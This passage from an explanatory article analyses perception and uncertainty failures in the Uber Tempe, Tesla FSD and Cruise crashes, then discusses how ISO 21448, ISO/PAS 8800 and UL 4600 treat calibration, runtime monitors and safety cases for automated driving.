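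Judging by the lane widths, she walked roughly 9 metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

### An unstable label with no effect on speed

The object's class changed at least seven times, but the software had no rule for slowing down in response. The car slowed slightly in the last 1.5 seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

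The software also treated an unknown velocity as a velocity of zero. Suppose that 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away, it had instead assumed a mean sideways velocity of zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second. By the time the car arrived, the standard deviation of the pedestrian's position would have been 5.7 metres, with about a 16% chance that she was in the car's lane. A planner with a 1% collision limit would have had to respond, even if the software had not classified her. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 67 metres.

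The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the system could not avoid it within its limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for the rate of change of deceleration. At those limits, full braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up. In such emergencies, Uber's design also applied what the company called "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over.

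The car travelled about another 18 metres during the delay. Even then, the design did not allow hard braking if it would only make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h. If it had started braking when it first predicted the collision, building up to 7 m/s² at the faster rate that Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

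Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. Of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking. But the delay applied only to emergencies, when a second matters most. If an alarm was false, easing off the accelerator a few seconds earlier would have been much less risky than an extreme manoeuvre.

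### What Uber changed, and what else went wrong

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed emergency braking even when braking could not prevent a collision. It raised the limit on the rate of change of deceleration to 20 m/s³. Its software also began to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the recorded sensor data. It reported that this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, and the new version included other changes, so the test does not show how much keeping the position history helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but its road testing had resumed on a one-mile loop and was limited to 40 km/h.

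In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than perception, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

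The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It found that two other factors contributed: the pedestrian was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently. Uber had also removed two safeguards by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one and switching off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving.

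### Tesla's warning for degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires human supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver in time to take over.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether it does so. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024).

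NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, again with late or missing warnings. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation is still open, and the agency has not concluded that the system has a safety defect.

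Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That does not mean the update would have prevented them, and Tesla identified no possible effect on the other six. NHTSA's concern covers both the original and updated systems.

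Tesla said in April 2025 that another change, "direct photon counting", eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for the tests behind this capability and a list of the cars that have it. The agency also asked which confidence value triggers each alert, how many degraded scenes the detector catches and misses, and how many training examples show fog, glare or dust.

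NHTSA asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked about changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had caused the system to miss more real problems. Tesla could have reduced false alarms by raising a threshold, which would also have delayed warnings, but the public documents do not show whether it did.

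Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The case still appeared to be open in early December, with no sign of a recall or a closing report. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the agency has not published how far the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

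### Cruise, October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then drove forward about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a redacted technical analysis it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

Before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's perception system had consistently detected her, classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her. The planner accounted for her predicted path and the Nissan's, but not for the possibility that they would collide. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

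The more preventable failure came afterwards. The software no longer tracked the woman's position correctly, and its collision detector wrongly registered a side collision. The car was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to reject the spot, so the car moved forward and reached 12 km/h.

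The cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a fault response 5.8 seconds after it hit her.

Her classification also kept changing after the Nissan hit her, as the woman's had in Tempe, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the car's response after the collision. The collision software treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian, so its response depended on her estimated position rather than her exact label.

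### What would have helped in each case

In Tempe, the system's outputs already contained the warning, so it did not mainly need a new way to estimate uncertainty. Keeping the pedestrian's tracking history when her classification changed would have preserved the best evidence that she was crossing. A forecast that covered a wider range of possible paths, with a planner that slowed down for them, would have provided some protection even without that history.

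In the Tesla crashes where FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, better uncertainty estimates for individual objects would have helped little, because there was no bounding box to attach a variance to. To help, a monitor would have had to recognise poor visibility from the images themselves and warn the driver early enough to brake.

Cruise's software acted on a wrong interpretation of the collision as if it were certain. An uncertainty threshold would have stopped the car only if the collision detector's uncertainty had been high, and the public analysis does not establish that it was. A safer rule would keep the car still after a collision until there is positive evidence that nobody is under it. Exponent said that an alert human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

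### What the logs leave out

The published timeline of the Tempe crash lists classes and predicted paths but no class probabilities or covariances, so it doesn't show how confident the classifier was when the label switched. If the scores were close to 0.52 for "vehicle" and 0.48 for "other", each frame already contained a warning, and the remedy would be a planner that uses the scores. If each new label scored 0.95, the individual frames looked certain and only the sequence revealed a problem, so the remedy would be better calibration or a check on how often labels change.

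Developers can sometimes recover missing scores by rerunning the original software on stored sensor data. Uber replayed such recordings in a simulation, but used newer software to find out what would have changed. To find out what the original system calculated, including any boxes it discarded for scoring too low, investigators would need its exact software and settings as well as the recordings.

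In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the visibility alerts issued during each crash drive, including those the driver could not see, and the time between the last alert and the crash. Such records might be more useful because they could distinguish a detector that issued no internal alert from one that worked but was followed by a late response, such as a driver warning ten seconds after the internal alert.

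Even complete crash logs would not show how often the same signal appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose a car passes 200 objects an hour, and its perception system reclassifies 5% of the harmless ones as often as the Tempe car's system reclassified the woman it hit. A rule that slowed the car every time would cause about ten unnecessary slowdowns an hour. Engineers would need logs from uneventful drives to know whether such a rule was practical.

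Companies can also withhold the relevant details. Stanford CIS (2024) noted in a commentary on the Cruise report that Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so the public record does not show whether the cause was a false alarm, a real perception failure or something else.

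## What safety standards require

In Tempe, Uber's software misread the scene without reporting a fault. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, deals with malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a programming error. It is less useful for a detector that runs as designed but still misses a pedestrian. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, which came later, cover errors of that kind. None of the three sets a maximum calibration error or a minimum AUROC, so developers have to choose these limits and argue that they are good enough.

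### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, applies to driver assistance as well as driverless cars. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in what engineers specified or limits in how well the system performs. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes an insufficiency. For example, if a detector misses pedestrians in spray, that weakness is the insufficiency, and a lorry throwing up spray is the triggering condition.

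Engineers who follow the standard look for such combinations, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and change the system if it doesn't meet them. For example, they might restrict where the car may drive or have it hand control to a person. They also sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, including with separate tests of sensing. For unknown ones, they have to estimate the remaining risk, usually from a lot of varied driving. If the criterion were one dangerous error per million hours, they would need about three million hours without such an error to be 95% confident of meeting it.

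"Unknown" here means unknown to the engineers, which is different from not learned by the network. The October 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a detector for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples of it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that was in its training data. An OOD monitor might flag the rare sign, although engineers know it exists, and miss the badly learned one because its images resemble the training data.

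Such a monitor can still help find unknown hazards if cars record the scenes that trigger it and engineers review them. But ISO 21448 is about the remaining risk, which a developer could also reduce with a better detector that reports no uncertainty.

ISO does not certify products, so the developer, its customers or an assessor they hire usually judges whether the work meets the standard. The 2022 edition is still current, although ISO began studying a working draft of its replacement in July 2026.

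### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the learned parts

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It describes how to build an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI in a particular project is safe. Its introduction explains that ISO could not list detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast.

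This document deals with uncertainty more directly than ISO 21448. It has one section on deriving safety requirements that manage uncertainty and another on metrics and thresholds. It also covers datasets, testing and the period after release, when developers should collect data from the road and re-evaluate their argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation among the sources of new requirements. For example, if cars in service were found to underestimate their position errors in rain, the developer would have to add a requirement to address this.

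Hodge and colleagues stress that such requirements should be measurable. They suggest that engineers specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". A requirement for position error could state how often the true position must lie inside the 95% region, for which road users and in what weather.

Choosing the numbers is harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not happened for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The translation is difficult partly because the tolerable error depends on where a pedestrian is and how much margin the planner leaves.

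*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives developers a worked example of the process applied to a learned object detector. ISO leaves it to others to check conformity with ISO/PAS 8800, as it does with ISO 21448.

The 2024 edition is current, but ISO lists it as due for revision. In October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a planned successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. *Part 1* covers definitions and *Part 2* covers general requirements. More detailed requirements for machine learning would come in later parts, so a common minimum for calibration seems unlikely soon. ISO also began work in June on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

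### UL 4600: a case for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third and current edition dates from March 2023 (UL, 2023). The developer must write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard also lists many topics, called *prompts*, that the developer must consider, including problems such as misleading sensor data and biased training data.

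A developer can respond to a prompt by excluding the situation from the operational design domain, but must argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that is not meant to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly mid-journey, so the developer argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the risk from such stops to be acceptable. This argument also depends on the vehicle detecting the snow. If it missed one snowfall in five, the developer would also have to show that the risk from vehicles that kept driving was acceptable.

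UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard defines "safe" in terms of the risk the safety case accepts, which gives the developer considerable freedom. For perception, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a pre-publication draft of the standard required at least the rates of missed and false objects and made other metrics optional. Under that wording, a developer could support its claim about perception without measuring calibration.

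The standard also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once vehicles are in use. One indicator might be the share of pedestrians in rain whose actual position is outside the stated 95% region, with an alert if it exceeds 5%. Cars could measure this without labels by checking early position estimates against more accurate ones made at closer range. A misaligned lidar could distort both, so the indicator might stay below 5% even though the estimates were wrong. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes "meta" indicators that monitor whether the original ones work as expected. Here, engineers could label a small sample of rainy encounters by hand and compare the results with the indicator.

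UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to check the safety case, but the assessor can work for the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team examine its technical content. The developer does not have to publish any of it, so outsiders may learn that a vehicle conforms to UL 4600 without seeing how well its uncertainty estimates performed.

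UL 4600 does not cover whether a human driver gets enough warning, so it would not settle the central question in the Tesla investigation.

### A short argument about rain

If a developer claims that "the detector's stated position error can be relied on in rain", the claim needs limits before anyone can test it. A more precise version is that, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, at least 95% of the pedestrians detected within 50 metres are inside their stated 95% region. The table breaks this version into parts.

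| What the developer must show | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The regions are large enough | At most 38 of 1,000 pedestrians, each from a separate rainy encounter, were outside their region | Most of the tests took place in drizzle, or good results on the pavement hid bad ones at the kerb |
| The reference positions are accurate | Test pedestrians carried precise satellite receivers | Annotators relied on the same rain-affected lidar points as the detector |
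| The car knows when the claim applies | The car's rain estimate matched roadside gauges | Lorries throw up spray after the rain has stopped |
| The test represents cars in service | The sensors and software are the same | An update changes the detector, or a worn wiper leaves water on the camera |

The limit is 38 because a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time if the true coverage were below 95%. The encounters have to be separate because errors tend to repeat from frame to frame.

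*CUBICS* (2026) estimates how well safety-related machine learning performs in different situations, and notes that even the presence of rain or darkness may be uncertain. If a car mistakes heavy rain for light rain, it will rely on a position error figure in conditions for which the developer did not test that figure.

There is evidence that stated uncertainty can be too low. In the CalibTrack experiment with fixed cameras, squared errors in simulated rain averaged 2.26 times the stated variance. If those errors followed a bell curve, a region meant to contain 95% of people would have contained only about 73%.

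The claim also covers only the pedestrians that the detector finds, so the developer needs a separate argument about those it misses. That argument may include a monitor.

### Why the monitor needs its own argument

In a hypothetical example, a detector misses 1 object in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of the misses, so both miss 1 object in 10,000. The rate can be much higher than this average in the conditions that matter.

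| Conditions | Objects | Detector misses | Monitor catches | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 (1 in 125) |
| All other conditions | 990,000 | 900 | 880 | 20 (1 in 49,500) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 (1 in 10,000) |

In heavy rain, the monitor lowers the miss rate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 125. This could happen if the detector and the monitor were trained on the same recordings and those contained little heavy rain. Hodge and colleagues warn that a shortage of unfamiliar examples can limit both the model and its monitor.

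They also distinguish *filters*, which use the features of the model they monitor, from *wrappers*, which are separate algorithms. A filter's performance depends closely on the model's. A wrapper can assess the input independently, but its errors may still coincide with the detector's if both use images from the same wet lens. Shared labels can cause the same problem. If annotators didn't label half-hidden people, a monitor trained on the detector's mistakes will not learn to flag it for missing them.

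To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of misses in heavy rain, a developer would need at least 29 independent misses, even if the monitor caught every one. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, the developer would have to label about 2,900 objects in heavy rain. A high detection rate on unfamiliar images would not be a substitute because unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily unsafe, as Hodge and colleagues also stress.

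A monitor also has to avoid unnecessary alarms. The TRIM lidar monitor could catch 95% of frames with errors, but only by also raising alarms on 76% of frames without errors. Even so, it would pass a requirement that covered only the catch rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore weighs the safety a monitor adds against the time it makes the system unavailable, and treats some perception errors as more hazardous than others.

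An alarm must also leave time to brake, and engineers need a method's worst-case running time to show that it will. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer report the worst case.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the driving function. Developers who give a learned monitor a safety role therefore need requirements and evidence for the monitor itself.

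### Whether an uncertainty score can support a safety claim

Some researchers see monitors as a practical route to certification. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that its monitor, FAME, can act as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262. FAME checks a system's behaviour against formal specifications and logs violations, so an assessor can trace each decision back to a safety goal. This traceability can show that the monitor works as specified, but not that the specifications cover the dangerous errors.

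*CUBICS* notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, and not how likely it is to fail. It favours turning evidence from operation into numerical guarantees that change over time. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also proposes updating a safety argument while the system runs. In its usual form, subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After $r$ results that support a claim and $s$ that contradict it, these are

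$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Eight supporting results and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 98 supporting results, the uncertainty falls to 0.02. Evidential networks use similar arithmetic, but they output the amount of evidence, whereas engineers can count these results directly. The count can still mislead if all 98 results come from dry roads.

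Hodge and colleagues are more doubtful about common uncertainty estimates. They consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, and suitable only for verification before release and for systems with low safety demands. They cite earlier work for this judgement and report no new tests. They note that neural networks often lack the theoretical guarantees needed for certification. Yet they expect OOD detection to be a vital part of safe autonomous systems, so what they oppose is relying on it too heavily.

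Part of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. For an alarm, a ranking is enough, so the developer can base the claim on the measured share of dangerous errors that a threshold catches. If a planner sets its margins from the stated error, the developer has to claim that the stated error is accurate. In both cases, the evidence comes from conditions that engineers thought to test, and neither a catch rate nor a calibration curve can establish what will happen in other conditions.

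Engineers can also design the car so that its safety depends less on the detector's uncertainty estimate. For example, the planner could assume a position error of at least 1 metre in rain, even when the detector estimates 0.2 metres, and widen the margin only when the estimate is larger than 1 metre. The safety claim would then depend mainly on whether 1 metre is enough, which engineers can test directly, but the car would drive more slowly than necessary whenever the detector really was accurate to 0.2 metres.
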